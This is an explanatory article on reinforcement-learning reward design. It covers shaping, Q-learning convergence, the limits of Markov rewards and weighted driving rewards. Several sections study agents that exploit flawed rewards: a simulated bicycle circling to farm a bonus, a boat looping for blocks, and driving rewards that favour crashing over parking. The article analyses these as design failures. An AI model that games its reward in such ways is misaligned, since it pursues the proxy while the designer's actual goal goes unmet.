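# Designing and Shaping Reward Functions: When Added Guidance Keeps the Optimal Policy

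## Rewards, optimal policies and three meanings of convergence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent or learner, takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward function is the rule that produces those numbers, and in most applications a person writes it.

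Writing a reward function is harder than it looks, because designers usually want it to do two things. It has to define the task, since the learner has no other information about what its designer wants, and often it also has to guide the learner towards completing that task. A robot that receives no reward until it reaches a door may wander for a very long time before it first gets there, so its designer adds a small reward for each step towards the door. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can shorten training a great deal, but it can also change which behaviour receives the most reward, and the learner then becomes very good at something its designer never wanted.

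### A short road with four positions

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a road with four positions in a row and a goal just past the fourth. The rider can move one position forward or, except at position 1, one position back. Every move has a reward of −1, apart from the move from position 4 into the goal, which has a reward of 100. The goal is a terminal state, meaning that the episode ends there.

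A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step it lies in the future. Klassen's road has no discounting, so γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, a rider who goes straight from position 1 to the goal would have a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70.2. Discounting makes an early prize worth more than a late one. It also keeps the return finite on a run that never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 per step forever adds up to −10.

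The value function V gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A star marks the values of an optimal policy. On this road V* is 100 at position 4, −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 at position 3, and so on back to 70.2 at position 1. Turning back at position 4 has a Q* of −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1, compared with 100 for going on. Taking the action with the largest Q* in each state gives an optimal policy.

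### Learning the table from experience

The learner does not start with that table. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates it from experience, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the full proof that it works. The learner begins with arbitrary entries. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one of them:

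Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest current estimate) minus the old entry. The update moves the entry a fraction α of the way toward the new estimate.

Suppose all entries start at zero, α is 0.5, and the rider goes straight to the goal every time. On the first run, the entry for "forward" at position 4 rises to 50 and the other three "forward" entries drop to −0.5. On the second run, the entry at position 3 rises to 21.75 because the entry at position 4 is now 50. The prize first affects the entry at position 2 on the third run and the entry at position 1 on the fourth. On a road of a thousand positions, this basic form of the algorithm would need a thousand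 such runs before the prize had any effect at the start, and a learner that begins by moving at random does not go straight to the goal every time.

### Stating the task and guiding the learner

This is why hints are appealing. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) divides reward design into reward engineering, which creates the reward function, and reward shaping, which modifies it to improve learning. The survey gives two slightly inconsistent definitions of shaping. One requires that shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged, while the other includes any supplemental reward that makes a problem easier to learn. The looser definition is more useful because it leaves us to check whether the optimal policy changes.

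The task reward R defines the task, and people judge the final policy by it. The designer adds the shaping reward F during training only, when the learner receives just the sum R + F. "Unpacking" an engineered reward means separating it into R and F by asking whether the designer wants each component for its own sake or only because it tends to lead to something else. In chess, a reward for winning belongs to R and a reward for capturing pieces belongs to F. A learner rewarded for captures can take many pieces and still lose the game.

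In practice, task rewards and added guidance are rarely so easy to separate. *CycleRL* (2026) describes a bicycle controller trained on a weighted sum of a constant reward for every time step the bicycle stays up, rewards for tracking the commanded speed and heading, and penalties that encourage smooth control. Tracking speed and heading is part of the task. The constant reward is both part of the task and guidance, because the designers want the bicycle to stay up and also expect this reward to speed up learning. But a bicycle that stands still without falling also collects it at every step, so the designers gave the tracking rewards larger weights to keep the learner away from this "stand-still" policy.

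### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of a hint also involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task. At each time step the learner receives the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the bicycle's tilt and how it is changing. It then chooses one of nine combinations of handlebar torque and shift of the centre of mass. The reward is −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, regardless of the direction of travel. The learner has solved the problem when it stays up for 1000 seconds, a ride of 2.8 km.

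A learner that can barely balance a bicycle will not reach a goal 1000 metres away by luck, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away from it. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote, in a passage that Klassen quotes. Circles of a certain radius are also physically very stable on a bicycle, which probably contributed to the behavior.

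Klassen's road gives a small example of the same mistake. If every forward move between positions earns a bonus of 3 and the final move stays at 100, a forward move brings +2 and a backward move −1, so each trip back and forth gains 1. Without discounting, shuttling forever is worth more than any finite prize. With γ = 0.9, the same bonus is harmless, because endless shuttling from position 4 is worth about 4.2, while going on is worth 100. At this discount factor, the bonus must exceed roughly 23 before turning back becomes the better choice. With the bonus kept at 3, shuttling is better once the discount factor exceeds about 0.995. A designer who sees no harm from a bad bonus at one setting therefore learns rather little about its effect at another.

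Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, recreated the bicycle problem on a 20 by 20 grid. The learner starts in one corner and receives a positive reward only on reaching the opposite one. They added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 independent runs of 100 episodes each, the learner with this bonus got worse as training went on, because it found a cycle that earned the bonus indefinitely. At their discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever is worth about 50 in bonuses, more than a modest reward at the goal. A similar bonus did much less damage in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the aim is to keep the episode going and a cycle can be good behaviour.

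DeepMind (2020) describes the same pattern in a boat-racing game, where the learner received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The optimal policy changed from finishing the race to going in circles. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such bugs to bonuses that are not calculated as the difference between numbers attached to the states before and after a move. When a bonus is calculated this way, the bicycle loses as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back.

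### Settling, optimality and speed

Whether the learner on the grid converged depends on what the word means. Convergence can refer to whether the algorithm settles, whether the policy it settles on is optimal for the task reward, or how soon it gets there. Watkins and Dayan prove a result about the first. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes a learner that "converges" in the first sense but not the second, because its policy is optimal with the shaping rewards and suboptimal for the original task. Ibrahim and colleagues use the third sense when they credit reward design with accelerating convergence.

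For settling there is a theorem. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table of Q-learning approaches Q* with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, the rewards are bounded, and the mean reward for each action in each state stays fixed.
- The learner keeps a look-up table with a separate entry for every state and action. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, and learners that use neural networks sometimes fail to settle at all.
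- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, an entry can move any distance from a bad starting value. Because their squares have a finite sum, the late adjustments are small enough for random noise to average out. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions, but a constant rate of 0.5 fails the second.

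Without discounting, Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires the agent to end up in an absorbing goal state whatever it does. Klassen's road violates that condition because a rider can shuttle back and forth forever, and with the bonus of 3 the undiscounted values have no finite limit. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment used Sarsa(λ). Unlike Q-learning, which updates with the action that currently looks best, Sarsa(λ) belongs to a family of algorithms that update with the action the learner actually takes next. Singh and colleagues point out that a convergence proof for this family has to specify more about how the learner explores.

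None of these conditions concerns what the reward is for, and the proof shows why. Watkins and Dayan imagine each experience on a card that records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate. The stack of cards defines an artificial decision process. To take an action, one searches down from the top for the latest card with the same state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's learning rate. On heads, one collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, one searches further down for another match, and on reaching the bottom card receives the table's starting value.

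The game's optimal values equal the current entries of the Q-table. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real process, so its optimal values approach the real ones. Apart from the starting values, whose influence fades, every reward in the game is read from a card. If the learner trained on R + F, the cards record R + F and the table converges to the optimal values for R + F, because the argument never uses the task reward on its own.

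The optimal Q-values below show the gap in the road example, with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 25 for each forward move between positions.

| Position | Task reward only: forward | Task reward only: back | With the bonus: forward | With the bonus: back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.2 | – | 144.1 | – |
| 2 | 79.1 | 62.2 | 133.4 | 128.7 |
| 3 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 121.6 | 119.1 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 100.0 | 108.4 |

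A Q-learner that trains with the bonus can satisfy every condition of the theorem. Its Q-values then converge to those in the two right-hand columns, and it moves forward to position 4, turns back, and alternates between positions 3 and 4 forever. More training doesn't correct this, because the values it converges to favor turning back. Measured by the task reward, its return from position 4 is −10, whereas continuing forward would have earned 100.

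The theorem describes a limit and gives no rate of convergence, so two learners that meet its conditions can differ enormously in how long they take. Wiewiora, drawing on work by Koenig and Simmons, considers tasks in which the learner must find a goal region. If the initial Q-values are lower than the optimal ones, the learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. If they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, polynomial time is enough. The task reward and the optimal policy are the same in both cases. Changes to the algorithm can matter as much. Some twenty years after the circling bicycle, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to balance a bicycle and steer it to a target without shaping.

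## Choosing a reward for a learner that is limited

A Q-learner with unlimited time reaches the best policy for whatever reward it trains on, so its designer could simply use the task reward. Actual learners have short lifetimes, small memories and limited foresight, so the task reward is often a poor choice among the rewards a designer could give them.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as a search problem. The search requires a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and a fitness measure. To score a candidate, one draws an environment, lets the agent learn there for a lifetime with the candidate as its reward, and applies the fitness measure to everything that happened. The candidate's score is its average fitness over many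 draws, and the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest score. Fitness is the standard for evaluation here, as the task reward usually is, and the candidate is the entire reward that the learner receives, equivalent to R + F.

Because the score covers the entire history, a learner's early mistakes count against the reward function it learns from. Later versions often score only the final policy. In *STRIDE*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write reward code for humanoid robots. They look for the reward whose trained policy has the highest fitness, and assume that the designer can learn a policy's fitness only by testing it. The two ways of scoring can favor different rewards, since a reward that leads slowly to an excellent policy may score badly over a lifetime.

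Singh and colleagues tested their version on an agent in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. They ran a Q-learner for 75,000 steps under each of 3,240 rewards, which differed only in the values they gave to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

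Many reward functions outperformed the obvious choice, which rewards the agent for not being hungry and ignores thirst. The best gave 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, 0.5 for being neither, −0.01 for being hungry only and −0.05 for being both. Every function that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough. Eating depends on water, so a Q-learner with unlimited time would learn that water is useful even without the penalty, which probably helps by saving time.

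In a second experiment the food was in boxes, and in one condition it appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box than for doing nothing, so the agent practised opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could eat as soon as food appeared.

### A bird with three steps of foresight

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked when a designer gains by giving an agent a goal other than the designer's own. Their clearest example is a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor open only at the left. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The reward that matches this goal is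 1 on each step when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bird has just eaten at the end of the top corridor and the next worm is at the end of the bottom one. It needs eight steps to get the next reward: two left, two down, two right, one to eat the worm and one more to collect the reward. A bird that plans eight steps ahead finds this reward and goes straight to the worm. If the bird plans only three steps ahead, every plan it can consider has a total reward of 0, so it chooses at random, and at the dead end only one of its five actions moves it.

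Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird has not taken recently. If it last took an action in the same state c steps ago, the bonus is 1 − 1/c, multiplied by a weight. Before weighting, the bonus is 0.5 after two steps, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. Even a bird that looks one step ahead can compare these bonuses, which encourage it to avoid what it has just tried and enter the other corridors. With the best weights, a bird with a given foresight sometimes did as well as one that planned two steps further using the designer's own objective. The bonus made no difference to a bird with no foresight, which acts at random whatever the reward, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead.

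In another version the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it.

| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Learns from the designer's own objective | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Learns from the best reward found (weight 0.147 on being satiated, 0.989 on the recency bonus) | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Tracks where the worm could be, without limits | 0.1153 | 9 |

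The bird with the designer's own objective ate, on average, fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. This was far worse than chance, even though the objective was correct.

Reward weights tuned in one environment also worked to some extent in another. Two further environments each had a spot where the bird's model of the world was wrong, a dark room in one and a strong fan in the other, and a penalty for model error taught the bird to go around it. In the dark-room environment, the bird got 0.0138 worms per step with the designer's own objective as its reward, 0.0895 with the reward tuned for that environment, and 0.0896 with the reward tuned for the fan. Sorg and colleagues acknowledge that two small grids are not much evidence.

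None of these bonuses comes with a proof that it keeps the optimal policy. Sorg and colleagues contrast their aim with that of Ng, Harada and Russell, whose shaping rewards are meant to speed up convergence to the policy the learner would reach anyway. A bird that cannot see the worm should never stop exploring, so it has no final route to converge to. Policy invariance preserves the best policy for a learner without limits, but a limited learner may be unable to find or carry out that policy. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

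### Tasks that no reward captures

The search for a reward can succeed only if some reward captures what the designer wants. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that such a reward always exists for a single deterministic policy: +1 when the agent's action agrees with the policy and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write this reward already knows the policy the agent is meant to learn, and many tasks accept several policies or specify more than one policy can express.

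Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three ways to state a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Each of them must be optimal, and every other policy must have a lower expected return from the start state.
- A partial ordering of policies, for instance some great, some good and some that the agent must avoid. Expected returns must follow the ordering.
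- A partial ordering of trajectories of fixed length, such as "reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

They considered finite environments, deterministic policies and Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition. For each way of stating a task, they proved that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

For some tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, no reward function makes all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. The reason is easier to see with two states and two actions, where the designer accepts only the two policies that choose a different action in each state. Suppose a reward makes both of them optimal. All optimal policies share the same Q*, so both actions must tie for the highest value in each state. Every combination of actions is then optimal, including the two that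 the designer rejects.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) turns this argument into an exact condition. A set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that use only permitted actions, where each state has its own list of permitted actions. So no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

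Some failures disappear if the designer only requires the acceptable policies to rank above the bad ones, instead of requiring them all to be optimal. If only the policy that takes the second action in both states is bad, no reward makes the other three exactly optimal without making the bad one optimal too. But a slightly lower reward for the second action ranks all three above the bad policy. Abel and colleagues also sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward fit some of the sets, and the share that a reward did fit fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Such failures therefore also occur outside textbook examples, although random sets of policies are hardly typical of what people want from a robot.

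### What the designer's preferences must be like

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from the designer's preferences. The hypothesis, from Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one received number. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between gambles over histories, where a history is the sequence of what the agent observes and does. They prove that a Markov reward can represent this preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions, the first four of which are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

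- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if the designer prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of C does not change that.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

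The value u of a history then obeys u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h). Suppose history A is worth 10, history B is worth 4, and transition t has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5. With t in front, A is worth 6 and B is worth 3. The discount factor halves the gap between them from 6 to 3, and the reward for t doesn't affect the gap. The discount factor may vary between transitions, which is more general than the single discount factor of a standard MDP.

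The two-state task breaks the fifth condition. The designer wants the agent to take the second action after the first, and the first after the second. A common factor can shrink or close the gap between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it. One remedy is to let the state record what the agent did earlier. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, fails for a different reason. The two policies produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues assume that nobody prefers one of two identical outcomes.

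Under the five conditions, r is unique up to a positive scale factor. This uniqueness comes from fixing the designer's preferences over every finite history, including runs that stop halfway. A designer who cares only about which policies are optimal has much more freedom. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a notation and preferences as their meaning, so different rewards can express the same preferences. Potential-based shaping relies on this, changing the reward while keeping the same optimal policies.

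The conditions exclude some reasonable goals. For example, a taxi might need to save as much time as possible without letting its expected energy balance fall below zero. Plan A saves 1 minute with a balance of 0, and plan B saves 2 minutes with a balance of −1, so the designer must choose A. Plan C saves no time and has a balance of +1. An equal mixture of B and C has a balance of 0 and saves 1 minute on average, while an equal mixture of A and C saves only half a minute. The designer now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that writing down a reward rules out goals that cannot be compared or measured on one scale.

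Later papers relax different conditions. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, handle goals that depend on the whole distribution of returns, such as doing well in the worst cases or keeping the return near a target. They add a running total of past rewards, the "stock", to the state, so the agent can act more cautiously or more boldly depending on the rewards it has already received. After a reward r′, the stock c becomes (c + r′)/γ. With this method, a single trained agent could aim for various specific scores in the video game Pong. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment and not to the agent's own randomising, which allows a goal that favours varied behaviour.

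### The cost of computing a good reward

How hard it is to find a reward depends heavily on what the designer can supply. Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that take a finite environment and an explicit task of one of their three kinds, and either find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first computes how often each state is visited under each acceptable policy and under each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for rewards under which the acceptable policies earn more than the others. If the reward may take only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case.

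The bird's designer has a score for each learning run but no list of acceptable policies. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate reward, but *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that this exhaustive search does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime, with convergence guarantees for an approximate solution.

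In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study how to change an existing reward as little as possible to keep a learner from taking actions that are forbidden in some states. Under the new reward, every nearly optimal policy must avoid the forbidden actions in every state it reaches and still perform well under the original reward. They found that this problem can be intractable. They measure the size of the change as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all state-action pairs.

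Even without the requirement that the agent do well under the original reward, approximating the smallest reward change is NP-hard. With N state-action pairs, this holds for any approximation factor of √(N^(1−p)) with p fixed between 0 and 1, which is about 22 for N = 1000 and p = 0.1. Getting the agent to adopt one chosen policy is much easier, and Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximation for it. Ruling out certain actions is harder because it can leave exponentially many policies, and the designer has to find the one that needs the smallest reward change.

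When actions do not affect which state comes next, each state can be solved separately. Suppose a state has a forbidden action with reward 5 and two permitted actions with rewards 3 and 1, and the designer needs a permitted action to beat the forbidden one by at least 1. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the 5 to 3.5 and raises the 3 to 4.5. Its size is about 2.1, compared with 3 for raising the 3 to 6. In general, though, a change in one state alters the value of actions in earlier states, so the states cannot be solved separately. Banihashem and colleagues then use local search on a substitute problem, with a bound on how far its optimal solution can be from the best reward.

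These results concern an agent that plans with a full model, and they provide little information about learning speed. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) aims for rewards that keep the optimal policy, are easy to interpret and are informative, meaning that they speed up the agent's progress towards optimal behaviour. In one method a teacher designs the reward once, and in another the teacher keeps adapting it to the learner's current policy. Both assume that the teacher already has the optimal policy and its value function. That suits teaching a known task, but it removes much of the reason for training the learner. In a third method, the agent has no teacher and constructs its own reward signals during training, using intrinsic rewards and exploration bonuses.

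### Designing rewards by hand

Most designers have neither an optimal policy nor a list of acceptable ones. Dewey (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, argued that as learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult. This assumes that autonomous systems act with less human correction, which makes the reward more important, and that more general systems have more ways to earn reward, including ways their designers never considered, which makes it harder to design.

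Abel and colleagues showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which supports the second premise. A designer who does not know where the agent will end up may therefore be unable to choose a suitable one. The bird example partly answers this problem, because the bird no longer needed a separate goal once it could plan far enough. More capable learners may need less guidance but also be better at exploiting a mistake in the task reward. If so, Dewey's principle holds for the task reward R and is much weaker for the added guidance F.

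Christiano's essay "The reward engineering problem" starts from a more favourable assumption, that an overseer who has to reward a single action can judge how good it is. The remaining problem is to turn that judgement into a usable training signal, even though the overseer may be inconsistent, the consequences may lie far in the future, good actions may be rare and each judgement takes time. The assumption can fail if the overseer doesn't understand what a capable agent has done, and Christiano deliberately leaves the hardest parts of the problem aside. Sequences of actions add a further difficulty. In the two-state task, neither action is good or bad by itself, so an overseer who sees one action at a time has no basis for judging it.

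*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how practitioners design rewards. In a version of the hungry-and-thirsty task, experts adjusted a reward, trained a learner and adjusted the reward again. They tended to choose rewards that suited the learning algorithm they were using but could do badly with another. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' definition of an optimal reward, which is specific to one agent. Such a reward becomes a problem when the designer reuses it with a different learner or treats it as a description of the task.

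The experts also tended to rate each situation on its own, but a learner maximises the sum of rewards over time. Not being thirsty is a fairly good state for an animal. But if it is rated too highly, the learner can do better by staying near the water than by going to eat, much like the agents that were given too much reward in Singh and colleagues' search.

Such errors are hard to check for when nobody has written down the true objective. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a study in which 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds of revision. The researchers had no correct reward for comparison, so they counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They left these criteria out of the reward and used them only to test the resulting behaviour.

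## Splitting a reward into terms, weights and stages

Most rewards that people write by hand are weighted sums:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a reward term, a measured quantity such as distance covered, and each w is a weight that sets how much one unit of that quantity adds to the reward. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doesn't change how policies rank. A designer can pick sensible terms and still get the ratios badly wrong.

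### What a crash costs

The developers of the CARLA driving simulator published a reward with five terms. At each time step, the car gains 1 for every metre of progress along its route and 0.05 for every km/h of added speed. It loses 2 times any increase in each of two shares, the share of the car on the pavement and the share in the other lane. It also loses 0.00002 times any increase in collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1.

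*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) estimates the undiscounted returns for a one-kilometre route. A successful drive earns 1003, a drive that ends in a total wreck halfway earns 501, and a car that stays parked earns 0, so a guaranteed crash scores higher than staying parked under this reward.

Suppose the designer keeps the other terms and raises the weight on damage to w. The crash then earns about 501 − w, so parking is better than a guaranteed crash once w exceeds 501. The weight must be much higher to make parking better than driving with occasional crashes. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 1003 + 0.1 × (501 − w), which stays above zero until w reaches about 9,500.

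| Weight on damage | Return of a crash halfway | Expected return with one crash in ten trips | Safe trips per crash at which driving ties with parking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 501 | 953 | none needed |
| 1,000 | −499 | 853 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | −9,499 | −47 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | −999,499 | −99,047 | 997 |

Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of its weight. At a steady 60 km/h, the weight would have to exceed 3,000, rather than 501, before parking earned a higher return than driving to a certain crash.

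Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for nine published driving rewards, and the crash scored higher than the parked car under seven of them. One of the seven was for a racing game, where road standards shouldn't apply. For the other two rewards, they calculated the collision rate at which driving and parking score equally. One of these, for crossing an intersection, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for a successful crossing, so driving ties with waiting at about five successful crossings per crash. The more cautious of the two ties at about one crash per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. Their figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but those assumptions would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

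One practical argument for low crash penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may correctly conclude that it should not drive, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty depends on how good the learner currently is, whereas the task does not. They would keep the realistic weight in the task reward R and help the beginner separately, either by starting from a reasonably good policy or by adding temporary shaping that penalizes crashes lightly at first and raises the penalty to its full value as the driving improves.

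Of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 rewarded means, such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight, as well as outcomes. They examined eight of these closely, and none described which part of its reward was shaping. Staying in lane usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically. A fuel term can conflict with safety too, but fuel is a real cost, so a trade between the two can be worth making if the weights are correct. The designer gains nothing by trading safety against a lane-change penalty.

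Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards for driving. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the learner drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers paid too little attention to reward design, particularly to combining conflicting objectives.

### From objectives to weights

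*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure to replace this trial and error. The procedure starts with a description of the task in ordinary language and ends with a weighted sum.

The designer begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both matter because they help to "minimise time". The designer stops when the remaining objectives matter for their own sake, then finds at least one measurable quantity, called an outcome variable, for each. Time can be measured as trip duration in seconds. Collisions are harder to measure, and Shi and Knox give peak acceleration or jerk as an example. That seems a poor substitute, since a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child also produces a high peak. They warn that a learner can exploit such proxies, and suggest using several so that the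 only way to score well on all of them is to do roughly what the designer wants.

The next step is to choose which outcome variables become reward terms. Many overlap, so penalizing both collisions and repair bills, for example, counts the same damage twice. Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and assign each variable a measurement cost. The designer marks the variables that the reward must account for. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The task is to find the selection with the lowest total measurement cost that covers every marked variable.

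Suppose the designer marks two variables: injuries, which cost 3 to measure, and repair bills, which cost 2. Crash severity costs 2 to measure and affects both, while wear costs 1 and affects only repair bills. Selecting the two marked variables costs 5. Selecting crash severity and wear costs 3 and also covers both marked variables, because it includes every cause of each. Crash severity alone would not cover repair bills, because wear also affects them.

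Finding the lowest-cost selection is equivalent to the minimum-cut problem. Each variable becomes a pipe whose capacity is its cost, and each arrow becomes a connection of unlimited capacity. The lowest-cost selection is then the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal stops all flow from the root causes to the marked variables. Existing algorithms solve this exactly in polynomial time.

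The procedure assumes that someone can determine the causal links and that the graph has no loops. Where two variables affect each other, Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from the one that can be measured first. More seriously, selecting causes in place of effects can undo the first step. If following distance is easy to measure and is the only cause of collisions in the graph, the algorithm may reward following distance, even though it is a means rather than an outcome. The definition of coverage also doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum of the causes ranks behaviour as the effect would. For example, injuries may rise steeply with crash severity above a certain speed, which one fixed weight cannot express.

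The procedure fits the weights w by having a person compare pairs of hypothetical trajectories. If one trajectory has measurements x and the other has y, preferring x means that w·(x − y) ≥ 0, where the dot stands for multiplying term by term and adding the results. Each answer therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The algorithm constructs the next pair so that the plane passes through a central point of the remaining region, and each answer then removes a large part of that region.

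With two terms, kilometres driven and crashes avoided, the only unknown is how many kilometres are worth one crash. If the designer would not accept an extra crash for 1,000 extra kilometres, the answer is more than 1,000. For n terms, finding the weights takes O(n log κ) such questions, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region of weights and ε is the permitted error. With five terms, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45, though the bound leaves out a constant factor. Making the permitted error a hundred times smaller adds only about 33 to this count.

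This bound assumes that the true preferences fit a weighted sum and that the person answers consistently. By default it also assumes that no weight is negative, which means the designer has to define every variable so that more is better. A mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true weights, because the algorithm never drops a constraint. Comparing whole trajectories avoids the experts' habit of rating each situation on its own. But the crash weight depends on questions about one crash in hundreds of thousands of kilometres, and people may well be bad at answering those. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so how well people would answer is an open question.

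A weighted sum can also be the wrong form for a reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a term for the share of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passenger halfway gets the same average score from this term as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

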